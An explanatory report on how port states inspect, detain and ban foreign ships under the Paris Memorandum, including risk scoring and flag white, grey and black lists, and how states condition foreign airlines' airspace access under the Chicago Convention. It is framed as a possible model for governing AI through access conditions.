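# Port state control and airspace access conditions as ways to enforce safety rules, and their use for AI

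## Who enforces safety rules on foreign ships and aircraft

Port state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they visit. Inspectors who find serious breaches of international rules can hold a ship until its owner fixes them. Similarly, a government can refuse a foreign airline entry to its airspace when the airline, or the authority that supervises it at home, falls short of international standards. In both cases the country has little authority over the foreign operator, but it controls entry, which the operator wants, and makes entry depend on compliance. Some writers on AI governance have proposed using the same approach for AI, by placing conditions on access to markets or computing power.

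Port state control and airspace access conditions fill a gap between writing international safety rules and enforcing them. Two United Nations agencies write most of the rules, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for ships and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for aircraft. The IMO cannot fine an owner or detain a ship. ICAO is similarly limited, although its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, gives it slightly more power (text in UK Foreign Office, *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, 1953). Under Article 54, ICAO's Council must report any infraction to the member states, and must take it to the full Assembly if the offending state does not act within a reasonable time. Two other articles set penalties, one for airlines and one for states, but these apply when someone defies a ruling in a dispute between governments, so a country that simply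 employs too few safety inspectors is unlikely to face them.

That leaves the country of registration, which has the first duty to enforce the rules on its own ships and aircraft.

### The flag state and the market for flags

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, known as its flag state. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires the flag state to keep a register of its ships and exercise effective control over them "in administrative, technical and social matters". It must see to the ships' construction, equipment and seaworthiness, and to the training and working conditions of their crews. It must also have a qualified surveyor examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. In carrying out these duties, the flag state must conform to generally accepted international regulations, mostly the IMO's conventions.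 Under Article 217, if a ship breaks the pollution rules, the flag state must stop it from sailing until it complies.

Many flag states delegate surveys to recognised organisations, which are private bodies, usually classification societies, that examine ships and issue certificates in the state's name. The shipowner normally pays them. The maritime authorities of Europe and Canada, which pool their port inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), grade these organisations by the results. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* lists 11 of them as high performance, 18 as medium and 3 as low. The authorities also noted that the number of serious defects for which a recognised organisation was responsible remained higher than in previous years.

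A bigger weakness is that shipowners choose the flag. Open registries, which critics call flags of convenience, accept ships with foreign owners. They earn fees from each ship, and an owner who finds one flag demanding can move to another. When a neglected ship sinks or leaks, the harm falls on its crew and the nearest coast, and seldom on the flag state. Registries therefore have a reason to compete on leniency, or at least to avoid inspecting ships too closely.

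Flag states vary widely in how far they enforce safety rules. The three largest open registries, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, accounted for just over a third of the inspections that the Paris MoU authorities carried out from 2023 to 2025 (about 17,200 of roughly 49,800). All three were on the authorities' list of better-performing flags. Open registration therefore allows neglect but does not always lead to it, and the worst records belong to much smaller registries.

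Other states can do little about a flag state that neglects its ships. Under Article 94 they may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate, but they may not treat the flag as void. Tomas Heidar (2026), president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, traced the history of this rule in *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*. The convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. In 1956 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed that other states should have to recognise a ship's nationality only if this link existed. The states that agreed the 1958 convention on the high seas did not adopt the proposal. Guinea, in a case decided in 1999, and Guinea-Bissau, in one decided in 2014, still argued that they could disregard a flag if there was no genuine link. The tribunal rejected both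 arguments. It read the requirement as concerning the flag state's duties after it registers a ship, not as a condition for registration.

Critics reply that this reading protects flags of convenience and, more recently, the "shadow fleet" of ships that operate illegally to avoid sanctions, safety rules or insurance costs. Heidar answered that the two judgments settled less than the critics suppose. They established that another state cannot unilaterally refuse to recognise a flag. No one has yet asked the tribunal what else might follow when a flag state is unable or unwilling to control its ships. A related 2015 opinion on illegal fishing does limit what anyone could claim. Under that opinion, a flag state must make its best efforts to ensure that its ships comply, but a violation by one of them does not by itself put the state in breach. An injured country would have to show that the flag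 state had not made those efforts.

### Ports, and ships that only pass

Another state gets the chance to enforce safety rules when the ship comes into port. Waters on the landward side of the baseline, the line from which a state measures its territorial sea, are internal waters, where the state is sovereign. Ports normally lie within them because Article 11 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the outermost permanent harbour works as part of the coast. The convention gives foreign ships no general right to enter port, and several of its articles presuppose that the port state may set conditions of entry. Article 25 lets the state take the steps needed to prevent a breach of those conditions. Under Article 211, states that make pollution requirements a condition of entry must publish them and notify the competent international organisation, in practice the IMO.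 The same article provides for groups of states that adopt identical entry requirements, an arrangement close to a regional inspection agreement.

The port state's position is just as strong once the ship is in port. As Heidar explained, freedom of navigation does not apply in internal waters, so it does not include a right to leave port for the high seas. An order not to sail therefore does not violate that freedom.

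A ship that only passes the coast has far more protection. The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles from the baseline, and ships of all states have a right of "innocent passage" through it, meaning passage that does not harm the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The coastal state can make rules on navigation and pollution there, but it can regulate the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships only to give effect to generally accepted international standards. It also cannot discriminate between flags or impose requirements that in practice deny passage.

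A coastal state's powers to act against pollution are also weaker farther from shore and stronger when the damage is greater. In the territorial sea, officials with clear grounds to believe that a passing ship has broken the pollution rules may inspect it and, if the evidence warrants, detain it. In the exclusive economic zone, which lies farther out, the same grounds allow them only to ask for information. They may board the ship there only if a substantial discharge has caused or threatens significant pollution and the master has refused to answer or has given plainly false answers. They may detain it only with clear objective evidence of a discharge that causes or threatens major damage. Poor maintenance alone gives them little basis to act. In practice, according to the Paris authorities' report for 2025, ships that may be substandard cross members' coastal waters without calling at a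 port and so fall outside the inspection system.

International law limits a port state's power to punish a visiting ship for what it did on the high seas, as the *Norstar* case shows. The *Norstar* was a Panamanian-flagged tanker that refuelled yachts on the high seas. Italian prosecutors believed that its fuel business involved tax fraud, and Spain arrested the ship in the port of Palma de Mallorca at Italy's request. The ship was in internal waters, where it had no freedom of navigation, but the tribunal still held against Italy because Italy had applied its own criminal and customs law to a lawful activity on the high seas. According to Heidar, a state may extend its law in that way only where a treaty allows it. Article 218 of the 1982 convention, for example, allows a port state to prosecute a visiting ship for an illegal discharge on the high seas. Otherwise, a port state is safest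 legally when it checks a ship's condition on arrival against rules that most states have accepted. Governments sometimes demand more than those rules require, which leads to disputes.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. If ports applied the IMO's conventions only to ships of member states, an owner could escape them by moving to a flag outside the convention, and countries would have a reason to stay out in order to attract such owners. The conventions address this with a clause on "no more favourable treatment", which bars member port states from going easier on the ships of non-members. RISK4SEA's *1.5 Ships of Non-Parties*, a reprint of part of the IMO's guidance for inspectors, lists the clause in the main treaties on safety of life at sea, loading limits, pollution, crew training, hull coatings and ballast water. A ship from outside a convention does not carry the certificates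 that members issue under it, so the inspector has to judge the ship and crew more directly. The guidance calls for an inspection and a level of safety equivalent to those for members' ships. The IMO has since updated its inspection procedures, and the current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to The Manila Times' *IMO activates new port inspection protocols* (2026).

Under the law of port entry, a country can face the consequences of a treaty it declined to sign. The clause sets a condition for individual ships to use another country's port. It puts no duty on the flag state, which remains free to build and crew its ships as it likes.

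### Airspace and Article 33

A receiving country has more legal control over foreign aircraft than over foreign ships. Under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, including its territorial sea. Article 6 requires scheduled flights to have permission to fly over or into a country, and the airline must keep to the terms of that permission. This applies even over the territorial sea, which a cargo ship may cross by right. Many states have exchanged overflight rights through a separate agreement, also signed at Chicago, but an airline that wants to land and pick up passengers still needs the host's consent. Charter and private flights have more freedom under Article 5, although a state can impose conditions on those that pick up or set down paying passengers or freight.

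For certificates, however, the convention limits what the receiving state can demand. An aircraft has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country issues or validates its certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licences. International air travel would hardly work if each country re-examined every foreign aircraft and pilot. Article 33 therefore obliges states to recognise one another's certificates and licences, provided that the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" that ICAO sets under the convention.

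The aviation regimes depend on this proviso. A government that finds another country below the ICAO minimum has no duty to recognise its certificates, and can withhold permission to fly while staying within the convention. Without the proviso, the government would have to accept certificates it doubted or break the convention. Because ICAO's members wrote the standards together, a refusal based on them is easier to defend than one based on American or European preferences. Article 11 also requires governments to apply admission rules to the aircraft of all member states without distinction as to nationality.

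A state that cannot or will not follow an ICAO standard may depart from it, though Article 38 requires the state to notify ICAO of the difference immediately, and ICAO then informs the other states. But an aircraft that failed to meet an airworthiness standard when its home country certified it must carry a list of the failures with its certificate, and under Article 40 it may fly abroad only with the permission of each state it enters. The same rules apply to crew whose licences fall short of the standards.

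How much Article 33 allows depends on what counts as a "requirement". On a narrow reading, the receiving state only compares the other country's regulations with ICAO's, so a country can pass by copying ICAO's standards into its law without employing anyone to apply them. The United States reads the condition more broadly. Its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses foreign authorities against eight elements, listed in *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The first two are legislation and regulations; the others include the qualifications of technical staff, surveillance of airlines and the resolution of safety concerns. The broad reading is more useful for safety because it covers whether the rules are applied, but it requires officials of one government to judge the competence of another, which is much more delicate than comparing two texts.

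The law of the sea has a similar rule with a different exception. Under Article 217 of the 1982 convention, states must accept a ship's pollution certificates unless there are clear grounds for believing that the ship's condition does not substantially match them. This exception concerns the condition of an individual ship, whereas the one in Article 33 of the Chicago Convention concerns the requirements of the country that issued the certificate. The difference partly explains why maritime authorities built a system for boarding ships while the United States built one for rating governments.

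### The *Amoco Cadiz* and Avianca 52

An accident also helped shape each system. On 16 March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged supertanker carrying crude oil from the Persian Gulf towards Rotterdam, lost its steering off Brittany, ran aground and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Several western European maritime authorities had just agreed to cooperate on inspections, mainly of living and working conditions on board. Public anger over the spill pushed them to go further. In January 1982 fourteen authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, which covered safety and pollution as well as working conditions, and it took effect that July.

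The accident shows why they wanted a regional agreement. France suffered the damage, but its inspectors had no chance to examine the ship because it was passing by without calling at a French port. Dutch inspectors would have had that chance at Rotterdam. A country on a busy sea lane depends on its neighbours' inspections as much as on its own. The Memorandum now has 27 active members, with Russia suspended since May 2022, and nine such regional agreements cover much of the world. IMO's *Port State Control* calls these inspections a "second line of defence" behind the flag state.

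The American programme is usually traced to Avianca Flight 52, a Colombian Boeing 707 that ran out of fuel on 25 January 1990 after long delays on its way to New York. It crashed on Long Island and killed 73 of the 158 people on board. The crash was ambiguous evidence about Colombia's oversight. US investigators mainly blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and never declaring an emergency, but also faulted the FAA's handling of traffic that night. The accident nevertheless drew attention to how little American officials knew about the supervision of the foreign airlines they were letting in.

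In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA traces the programme to a notice of 24 August 1992 that established procedures for examining foreign carriers. Two-thirds of the foreign authorities it first assessed had deficiencies in the safety oversight that the Chicago Convention requires, which gave the programme a firmer justification than the crash had. The countries assessed were presumably those with airlines that flew to the United States or wanted to, so the figure does not describe the world as a whole. But it does show that a certificate from an ICAO member was, at the time, weak evidence that anyone had checked the aircraft properly.

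### Checking the vehicle, the operator or the country

A receiving country can check the ship or aircraft itself, the company that operates it, or the country that oversees both. Port state control starts with the ship. An inspector on board can find a specific fault, such as a fire door that does not close, and the ship's owner bears the cost of the delay. Inspections take a lot of labour (the Paris authorities carried out 16,474 in 2025, about 45 a day) and cover only ships that come into port.

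A check on the operator covers how an airline maintains its aircraft, trains its crews and manages risk, and the result applies to its whole fleet. The European Union can ban a single airline on this basis without banning others from the same country.

According to the FAA, the American rating assesses a country's ability to adhere to international standards, not the ability of individual airlines. This saves work because one assessment covers every airline the country supervises, including any founded later. It also puts pressure on the government, the only party that can hire inspectors and change the law. However, it penalises well-run airlines for their regulator's failings and may admit careless ones because their regulator is good. In practice, authorities combine country-level assessments with checks on individual ships or airlines. The Paris members board individual ships but add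 up the results by flag and by recognised organisation, and the European Union can ban either a single airline or every airline that a given country certifies.

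## How a port inspects, detains and bans a foreign ship

On 17 September 2025, inspectors in the Polish port of Szczecin detained the *Rafina*, a ship registered in Togo. It was the ship's third detention in the Paris MoU region within 36 months. Nine days later, the Paris MoU (2025) announced that once the *Rafina* left Szczecin, it could not enter any port or anchorage in the region except those of its flag state. Togo is outside the region, so the Polish inspectors' decision led to the ship being banned from the ports of all 26 other member countries as well as Poland's.

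The Memorandum sets out the steps that lead to such a ban. The points and intervals below come from the text in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019). The members have since amended the agreement, and the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* lists the latest amendments as taking effect on 1 July 2025. But the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* gives the same points, and the intervals and ban periods match those in the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's July 2026 guidance, *MGN 711 (M) The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2026*.

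### Choosing which ships to inspect

Inspectors cannot board every ship, so they start with a database called THETIS, which the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) maintains for the Paris members. As the shipping association BIMCO explained in *The Inspection Regime on Paris MOU* (2018), THETIS shows each authority which ships are due for inspection and what inspectors elsewhere in the region have found on them. It also gives every ship a points-based risk profile, which it recalculates daily and after each inspection.

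| Factor | What earns points | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ship type | Chemical tanker, gas carrier, oil tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| Age | More than 12 years | 1 |
| Flag | On the black list, rated medium risk | 1 |
| Flag | On the black list, rated medium to high risk or worse | 2 |
| Recognised organisation | Low or very low performance | 1 |
| Company | Low or very low performance | 2 |
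| Detentions | Two or more in the past 36 months | 1 |

A ship with five or more points is high risk. To be low risk, a ship must meet all of a separate set of criteria. Its flag must be on the white list (the members sort flags into white, grey and black lists by detention record), and the flag state must have undergone an IMO audit. Its company and recognised organisation must both have a high rating, and at least one Paris member must recognise that organisation. The ship must also have had at least one inspection in the past 36 months, with no detention and no more than five deficiencies on any visit. A deficiency is a recorded failure to meet a convention requirement. All other ships are standard risk.

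To rate a company, THETIS divides the detentions across its fleet over the past 36 months by the number of inspections and compares the result with the regional average. It makes a similar comparison for deficiencies, counting most as one point but a failure in the company's safety management as five. A company whose detention rate is more than two percentage points above the average gets a low or very low rating, however few deficiencies its ships have. The average for 2023 to 2025 was about 4%, so a single detention is enough to give that rating to any company with sixteen or fewer inspections in three years. Every ship in its fleet then gets two extra points. An occasional detention is much less likely to lower a large operator's rating this way.

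The points for ship type do not match how often each type is detained. According to the Paris MoU's annual report for 2025, 1.4% of inspections of gas carriers and 2.7% of inspections of oil tankers ended in detention, compared with 6.8% for general cargo ships, which get no points for their type. Presumably the weights reflect how much harm an accident could do, since a burning gas carrier or a sinking ferry threatens far more people than a small freighter does. A general cargo ship can therefore have an old hull, a medium-risk black-list flag, a poor recognised organisation and two recent detentions, and still have only four points. However, two detentions would usually lower the company's rating as well, which would take the ship past five.

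A ship's risk profile determines when its next inspection is due. Inspectors may board a high-risk ship once five months have passed since its last inspection in the region, and must board it after six. The window is 10 to 12 months for a standard-risk ship and 24 to 36 months for a low-risk ship. Some events make an inspection compulsory regardless of this timetable, including a collision or grounding on the way to port, an alleged illegal discharge, and the loss of the ship's classification for safety reasons. For other events, such as a pilot's report, a crew member's complaint or a detention more than three months earlier, the port decides whether to inspect.

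The members also divide the inspections among themselves. Each country's annual quota depends on its share of the ships that call in the region, so a country with busy ports cannot leave inspections to its neighbours. Countries may miss up to 5% of the compulsory inspections of high-risk ships and 10% of the others. They may also postpone an inspection for up to 15 days if another member's port agrees to carry it out.

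### On board

An initial inspection starts with the ship's documents. The Memorandum lists 86 kinds that an inspector may need to see, depending on the ship, from the certificate of registry to records of the crew's hours of rest. The inspector also walks through the bridge, decks, holds, engine room, galley and living quarters, and checks that the crew has dealt with any deficiencies from the last visit.

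If everything seems in order, the inspection ends there. To carry out a more detailed inspection, the inspector needs "clear grounds" for believing that the ship, its equipment or its crew does not substantially meet the rules. Clear grounds include a missing or invalid certificate, signs of serious corrosion, a logbook that seems falsified, crew members who cannot communicate with one another, and a master unfamiliar with essential safety procedures. The more detailed inspection covers the suspect areas and others that the inspector picks at random from a list of fourteen, which includes fire safety, alarms and life-saving appliances.

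High-risk ships skip the initial stage and always get an "expanded" periodic inspection, in which the inspector covers all fourteen areas whether or not anything looks wrong. The same applies to tankers, gas carriers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old, even those of standard or low risk. In Britain, a ship due for an expanded inspection must stay in port until the inspector has finished.

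The "clear grounds" rule spares well-run ships long searches and gives inspectors more time for the others. But much then depends on the first hour on board, and a ship with convincing papers and a freshly painted deck may never have its emergency generator tested. Forged papers are a growing problem. At its May 2026 meeting, the Paris committee decided to develop guidance on ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates, as Marine Link (2026) reported.

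The flag state and its recognised organisation remain responsible for a ship's condition even after a clean inspection, because EU law does not treat the inspection as a survey or the report that the master receives as a certificate.

### Detention, repair and appeal

Inspectors do not detain a ship for most deficiencies. They can require the crew to fix a fault before departure, at the next port or within 14 days. In many of these cases, no official returns to check.

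Detention is for more serious faults. The test in the Paris MoU's *Detention and Action Taken* (2026) is whether the deficiencies are serious enough for an inspector to come back and confirm the repairs before the ship sails. To apply it, inspectors consider whether the ship and crew could navigate safely on the coming voyage, fight a fire in any part of the ship, abandon ship quickly, keep the engines and steering working, and avoid polluting the sea. Failing any one of these is a strong reason to detain the ship. Several lesser faults together can also justify detention. An unsafe ship should be detained at the first inspection, even if it plans to stay in port for weeks.

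The guidance lists many grounds for detention, such as steering gear that does not work, badly deteriorated lifeboats, a pipe fitted to discharge oily water past the filter, overloading, and a crew too tired to stand the first watch. Inspectors may also detain a ship on grounds not listed, except in matters of crew training and watchkeeping. A ship damaged by accident on its way to port can avoid detention if the master or owner reports the damage promptly and takes suitable steps to repair it.

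The authority immediately sends written notice of a detention to the flag state and, where relevant, to the recognised organisation that issued the ship's certificates. The members also publish the ship's name, company, flag and classification society, along with the reasons for the detention and its length. The owner pays for the inspection, and the ship stays in port until the authority receives payment or a sufficient guarantee. The owner also pays port fees and the wages of an idle crew, and may lose a charter, so several days of detention can cost far more than the repair.

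An owner can appeal a detention, but the ship stays detained during the appeal. This favours safety, since a ship that could sail once an appeal was filed might be thousands of miles away before anyone heard the case. But an owner who wins has usually already lost the time, and an owner who claims compensation for undue delay bears the burden of proof.

If a port lacks the dry dock or spare parts a ship needs, the authority may let the ship sail to a repair yard under conditions set out in the Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020). The flag state or its recognised organisation must confirm that the ship can make the voyage. The company must show a written repair contract or proof that it has ordered the equipment. The authority at the destination should agree to receive the ship and report its arrival. The ship normally sails without cargo.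 If the yard is outside the Paris MoU region, the ship is liable for another inspection at the first port it enters when it returns to the region.

### The ladder of bans

A ban, formally called a refusal of access, follows when a ship repeatedly arrives in bad condition. The third detention triggers a first ban if it falls within 36 months for a ship whose flag is on the black list, or within 24 months for one whose flag is on the grey list. The ban takes effect when the ship leaves port.

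A first ban lasts at least three months and a second at least twelve. The second can come quickly, because detentions that counted towards the first ban count again if they are still recent enough. After a second ban, any further detention brings a third, whatever the ship's flag and however much time has passed. The third ban lasts at least 24 months, and the authority can lift it only if the ship by then has a white-list flag, certificates from an organisation that a Paris member recognises and a company with a high rating. Otherwise the ban becomes permanent. Another detention after a third ban also bans the ship permanently.

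The condition about the company is hard to meet. Under the rating formula, a ban on any ship in a fleet automatically puts the company's detention rate in the worst band for 36 months, so a company with a ship under a third ban could not regain a high rating within the 24 months. The ship would need a new manager with a good record, and few such managers are likely to want it.

Waiting alone does not end a ban, even a first one. The company must apply to the country that imposed it and include a statement from the flag state that the ship complies with the conventions. A statement from a recognised organisation is not enough. The classification society must also visit the ship and confirm its condition. Inspectors then carry out an expanded inspection at the company's expense. Changing the ship's flag or owner after the ban does not lift it.

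Ships on white-list flags do not face a first ban for repeated detentions, which gives owners another reason to care about their flag. But the exemption depends on the ship's flag at the time of its latest detention, so an owner whose ship has been detained twice can avoid the ban by moving it to a white-list flag before a third detention.

A ship under any flag can be banned without any previous detentions if it sails without complying with a detention order, known as jumping detention, or fails to call at the agreed repair yard. These bans have no fixed length and last until the owner satisfies the authority that the ship complies. Without them, a detention would depend on the owner's goodwill, and an inspector would be taking a serious risk by letting a damaged ship leave for repairs. Of the 45 bans that the members imposed from 2023 to 2025, 33 followed repeated detentions, 11 followed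 a missed repair yard and one followed a jumped detention. Both of the bans on ships from Liberia, a white-list flag, were for missing the yard.

Under any of these bans, a port may still admit the ship because of force majeure, for overriding safety reasons or to reduce the risk of pollution, provided that the owner or master takes adequate steps to ensure safe entry. Without this exception, a ship in distress could be turned away and wrecked on a member's coast.

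### Why the ports act together

An owner who could avoid a strict port by using a lenient one nearby would have little reason to repair a ship. Cargo for much of Germany, for example, can go through Dutch or Belgian ports. If only one port inspected carefully, it would lose trade to its neighbours and might come under pressure to relax its inspections. The Memorandum's preamble mentions the need to avoid distorting competition between ports.

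The shared inspection record removes much of the advantage a substandard ship would gain by moving between countries. If a ship leaves Antwerp with a fault that its crew must fix at the next port, inspectors at that port can read about it in THETIS. Three detentions in different countries lead to a ban just as three in one country would, and the ban bars the ship from ports in most of coastal Europe and in Canada. Low-risk ships also benefit, because an inspection in one country counts in all the others, so they can trade around the region for two years or more without another routine inspection.

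A ban has less effect outside the region. The authority that bans a ship sends copies of its letter to several other regional agreements and to the United States Coast Guard, but these recipients do not have to close their own ports to the ship. It can still trade elsewhere if it finds cargo and insurance.

The Memorandum only recommends that members refuse a ship access to ports in the region after multiple detentions, and it describes itself as an understanding between maritime authorities. The European Union made the system binding on its member states through Directive 2009/16/EC, and Britain has written it into national regulations.

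### The inspections of 2025

The year's 16,474 inspections covered about 14,500 ships. Inspectors found at least one deficiency in 9,879 of the inspections (60%) and detained the ship in 688 (4.18%). The members imposed 19 bans, up from 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2023. Bans are rare compared with detentions, but the threat of one may influence many more owners than those whose ships are banned.

General cargo ships and bulk carriers accounted for 70% of the detentions. The detention rate for bulk carriers rose from 3.6% in 2023 to 5.4% in 2025. Container ships, which usually run to fixed timetables, had a rate of about 2%. Rates for smaller groups vary widely from year to year. The rate for livestock carriers fell from 15.1% to 4.3%, but inspectors visited them only 70 times in 2025 and detained three.

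The inspectors recorded 51,797 deficiencies in all. The largest groups were fire safety (16.8%), the ship's structure, machinery and electrical systems (11.6%), the crew's health protection, medical care and welfare (10.1%), life-saving appliances (9.3%) and safety of navigation (7.6%). The most frequent single entry, with 2,322 cases, was a failure of the company's safety management system, which inspectors record when individual faults suggest that nobody ashore is managing maintenance or training properly. Defective fire doors and other openings in fire-resistant walls came second, with 1,609 cases, followed by problems with crew members' employment agreements, dirty engine rooms and faulty electrical installations. A competent crew could find and fix many of these problems on an ordinary working day.

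The authorities are worried that the detention rate has risen since the pandemic, from 2.99% in 2019, and have urged companies to re-examine how they operate. However, the rate was close to 3.9% in both 2016 and 2017, so the recent figures look less unusual over a longer period. The authorities also found no particular type of deficiency behind the increase. Ballast water deficiencies did rise from 965 in 2024 to 1,591 in 2025, but the members ran a special inspection campaign on ballast water that autumn, so the rise may reflect closer inspection rather than worse ships.

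### Why detention rates differ between regions

This problem is greater in comparisons between regions. The United States detained ships in 0.94% of its inspections in 2024, down from 1.22% the year before, according to Marine Link (2025). The Paris rate for 2024 was 4.03%, more than four times as high. This difference does not mean that ships visiting Europe are four times as dangerous, or that European inspectors are four times as good.

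The choice of ships affects the detention rate even when inspectors apply the same standard. Suppose 1,000 ships visit a region, 100 of them neglected, and inspectors would detain 20% of the neglected ships and 2% of the rest. Inspecting 200 ships at random would give a detention rate of about 4%. Inspecting all 100 neglected ships and 100 others would give 11%, so better targeting would make the region look worse.

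Regional regimes differ in which ships they treat as high risk and how often they inspect them. The Abuja MoU's *New Inspection Regime (NIR)* (2023), which covers West and Central Africa, classes a ship as high risk from four points, compared with five in Paris. The Tokyo Memorandum, which covers much of the Asia-Pacific, also uses four points and inspects ships again sooner than Paris does, after two to four months for high-risk ships, five to eight for standard-risk ships and nine to eighteen for low-risk ships. Frequent inspections of ordinary ships tend to lower the share of inspections that end in detention, even if the ships are no safer. They may also prevent some neglect, which would lower the share further.

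The ships also differ between regions. Black Sea ports receive many old general cargo ships on short routes, the kind of ship that Paris inspectors detain most often. The detention rate there would probably be higher than in a region dominated by large container ships, even if inspectors in both regions applied the same standards. Some countries also belong to two regimes. Bulgaria and Romania are members of both the Paris and Black Sea agreements, while Canada belongs to Paris for its Atlantic ports and Tokyo for its Pacific ones.

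A detention rate is more useful for comparing groups of ships within one regime, or for tracking that regime over time if its targeting has not changed much. Even then, the rate covers only the ships that inspectors chose to board.

### Differences between inspectors, and the risk of bribery

Strictness is harder to observe than targeting because much of the procedure depends on the inspector's professional judgement. One inspector who finds a fire door that does not close may order the crew to repair it before departure and leave the master to make sure it is done. Another may see the same door as a sign of wider neglect and detain the ship. The guidance can allow either decision, but detention brings the owner extra days in port, a public record, a worse company rating and a step towards a ban, besides the repair. Countries whose inspectors have different habits could therefore report different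 detention rates for the same ships.

In 2025, inspectors recorded 4,744 detainable deficiencies, those serious enough to justify holding a ship, or nearly seven for each detention. The typical detention was therefore probably not a close call over one deficiency. But this average does not cover unsafe ships that inspectors failed to detain. Appeals do not correct those errors, because an owner whose ship was not detained has no reason to appeal. A crew member might complain, however, and the Memorandum lets ports inspect the ship again in response.

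The shared system makes a lenient inspection more damaging. Every inspection resets the time until the next routine one in all 27 countries of the region, so a careless inspection of a standard-risk ship can delay the next by ten months or more. The careless inspection also adds a clean result to the records of the ship and its company.

Inspectors' discretion and the high cost of detention also create openings for bribery. An owner may pay an inspector to overlook a fault, which leaves a dangerous ship at sea with a clean record. A dishonest inspector can also threaten to detain a sound ship unless the owner pays. This threat is more effective because an appeal does not release the ship, and a small payment may cost less than a day's delay. Such demands punish owners who have done nothing wrong and weaken the link between maintenance and free passage, on which the system depends.

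The Memorandum has several safeguards against bribery. Inspectors may have no commercial interest in the port or the ship, and may not work for the organisations that issue ships' certificates. They need seagoing, engineering or equivalent qualifications, at least a year's service or supervised training, and regular assessment under a common scheme. They must also give the master a written report, which makes it harder to invent a fault and then drop it in return for a bribe. Public records let other inspectors notice when a ship that passed easily in one port is in terrible condition in the next. These rules should reduce the risk, but they cannot show how often bribery occurs, and an inspection passed through bribery looks the same in the database as an ordinary clean one.

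The members also try to make inspectors' decisions more consistent through joint training and detailed instructions. The detention guidance warns inspectors against writing their own orders to the master when a standard one would do, because doing so leads to "disharmony" and makes the statistics less precise. Some of the instructions are confidential, as the Maritime and Coastguard Agency notes, so an owner cannot always check a decision against the rule behind it.

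### What changes in the European Union by July 2027

The European Union revised its port state control rules in Directive (EU) 2024/3099, which entered into force on 5 January 2025. Member states have until 6 July 2027 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024).

Under the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024), at least two inspectors should carry out each expanded inspection, and the authority must record its reasons if it sends only one. EU legislators based this on the amount of work involved. It should also make results more consistent and bribery more difficult, because two people would have to agree to overlook a fault. National inspection authorities will also need a certified quality management system, as flag administrations in the EU already do.

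Under the directive, a ship's risk profile will also take more account of its environmental performance. The legislators concluded that ships calling at EU ports had become safer over the previous decade, while inspectors were increasingly enforcing environmental rules that the old profile did not reflect. After the IMO finishes revising its measure of ships' carbon intensity, the European Commission will consider whether to include that too. Inspectors will enforce three more conventions, on ballast water, the removal of wrecks and ship recycling.

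The EU is also dropping the rule that ships due for an expanded inspection must announce their arrival 72 hours ahead, because the authorities already got that information from THETIS. Member states will have more freedom to postpone inspections, and inspections missed because of a pandemic, natural disaster or terrorist attack will not count against them. Fishing vessels of 24 metres or more, which the present system leaves out, will have a separate inspection scheme that member states can choose to join.

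The directive encourages the use of electronic certificates, which inspectors can check before boarding, leaving more time to inspect the ship itself. During the negotiations, the European Parliament agreed to drop a proposal to count such certificates in a ship's risk profile, according to a note by the Council of the European Union. Carrying electronic certificates will therefore not in itself improve a ship's profile.

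## How flag states are scored

Every inspection also counts towards the record of the ship's flag state. Once a year, the Paris members add up three years of inspections and detentions for each flag and sort the flags into white, grey and black lists. The current lists cover 2023 to 2025 and apply until 6 July 2027, according to the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*. There are 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey and 10 on the black. Ships under the ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections over the three years but 20% of detentions.

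A flag's rating affects every ship under that flag, however well the owner maintains the ship. Good owners therefore have a reason to complain to a careless registry or leave it, and the registry loses their fees if they leave. This puts commercial pressure on the flag state's government, which port inspectors have no authority over.

### The formula

Comparing raw detention rates would be unfair to small flags because chance has a large effect on small numbers. A flag with 40 inspections could easily have one detention in one period and four in the next without supervising its ships any differently. The formula in the Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) therefore sets two limits that allow for chance:

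Black limit = N·p + 0.5 + z·√(N·p·(1 − p))

White limit = N·p − 0.5 − z·√(N·p·(1 − p))

N is the number of inspections over the three years, and p is the allowable detention rate, which the members have set at 7%. A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and one in between goes on the grey list. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections are not listed.

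N·p is the number of detentions expected at a rate of 7%. The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far chance alone would typically move that number. With z at 1.645, a flag whose true rate was 7% would exceed the black limit by chance about one time in twenty, and fall below the white limit by chance about as often. The 0.5 is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate detentions, which come in whole numbers.

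Panama had 5,731 inspections, so a 7% detention rate would mean 401 detentions. The standard deviation is 19.3, which gives a margin of about 32 on either side and limits of 369 and 433. Panama had 338 detentions, which is below the lower limit, so it is on the white list. Comoros had 254 inspections, so 7% would be about 18 detentions, and the limit for the black list is 25. Comoros had 59 detentions, so it is on the black list.

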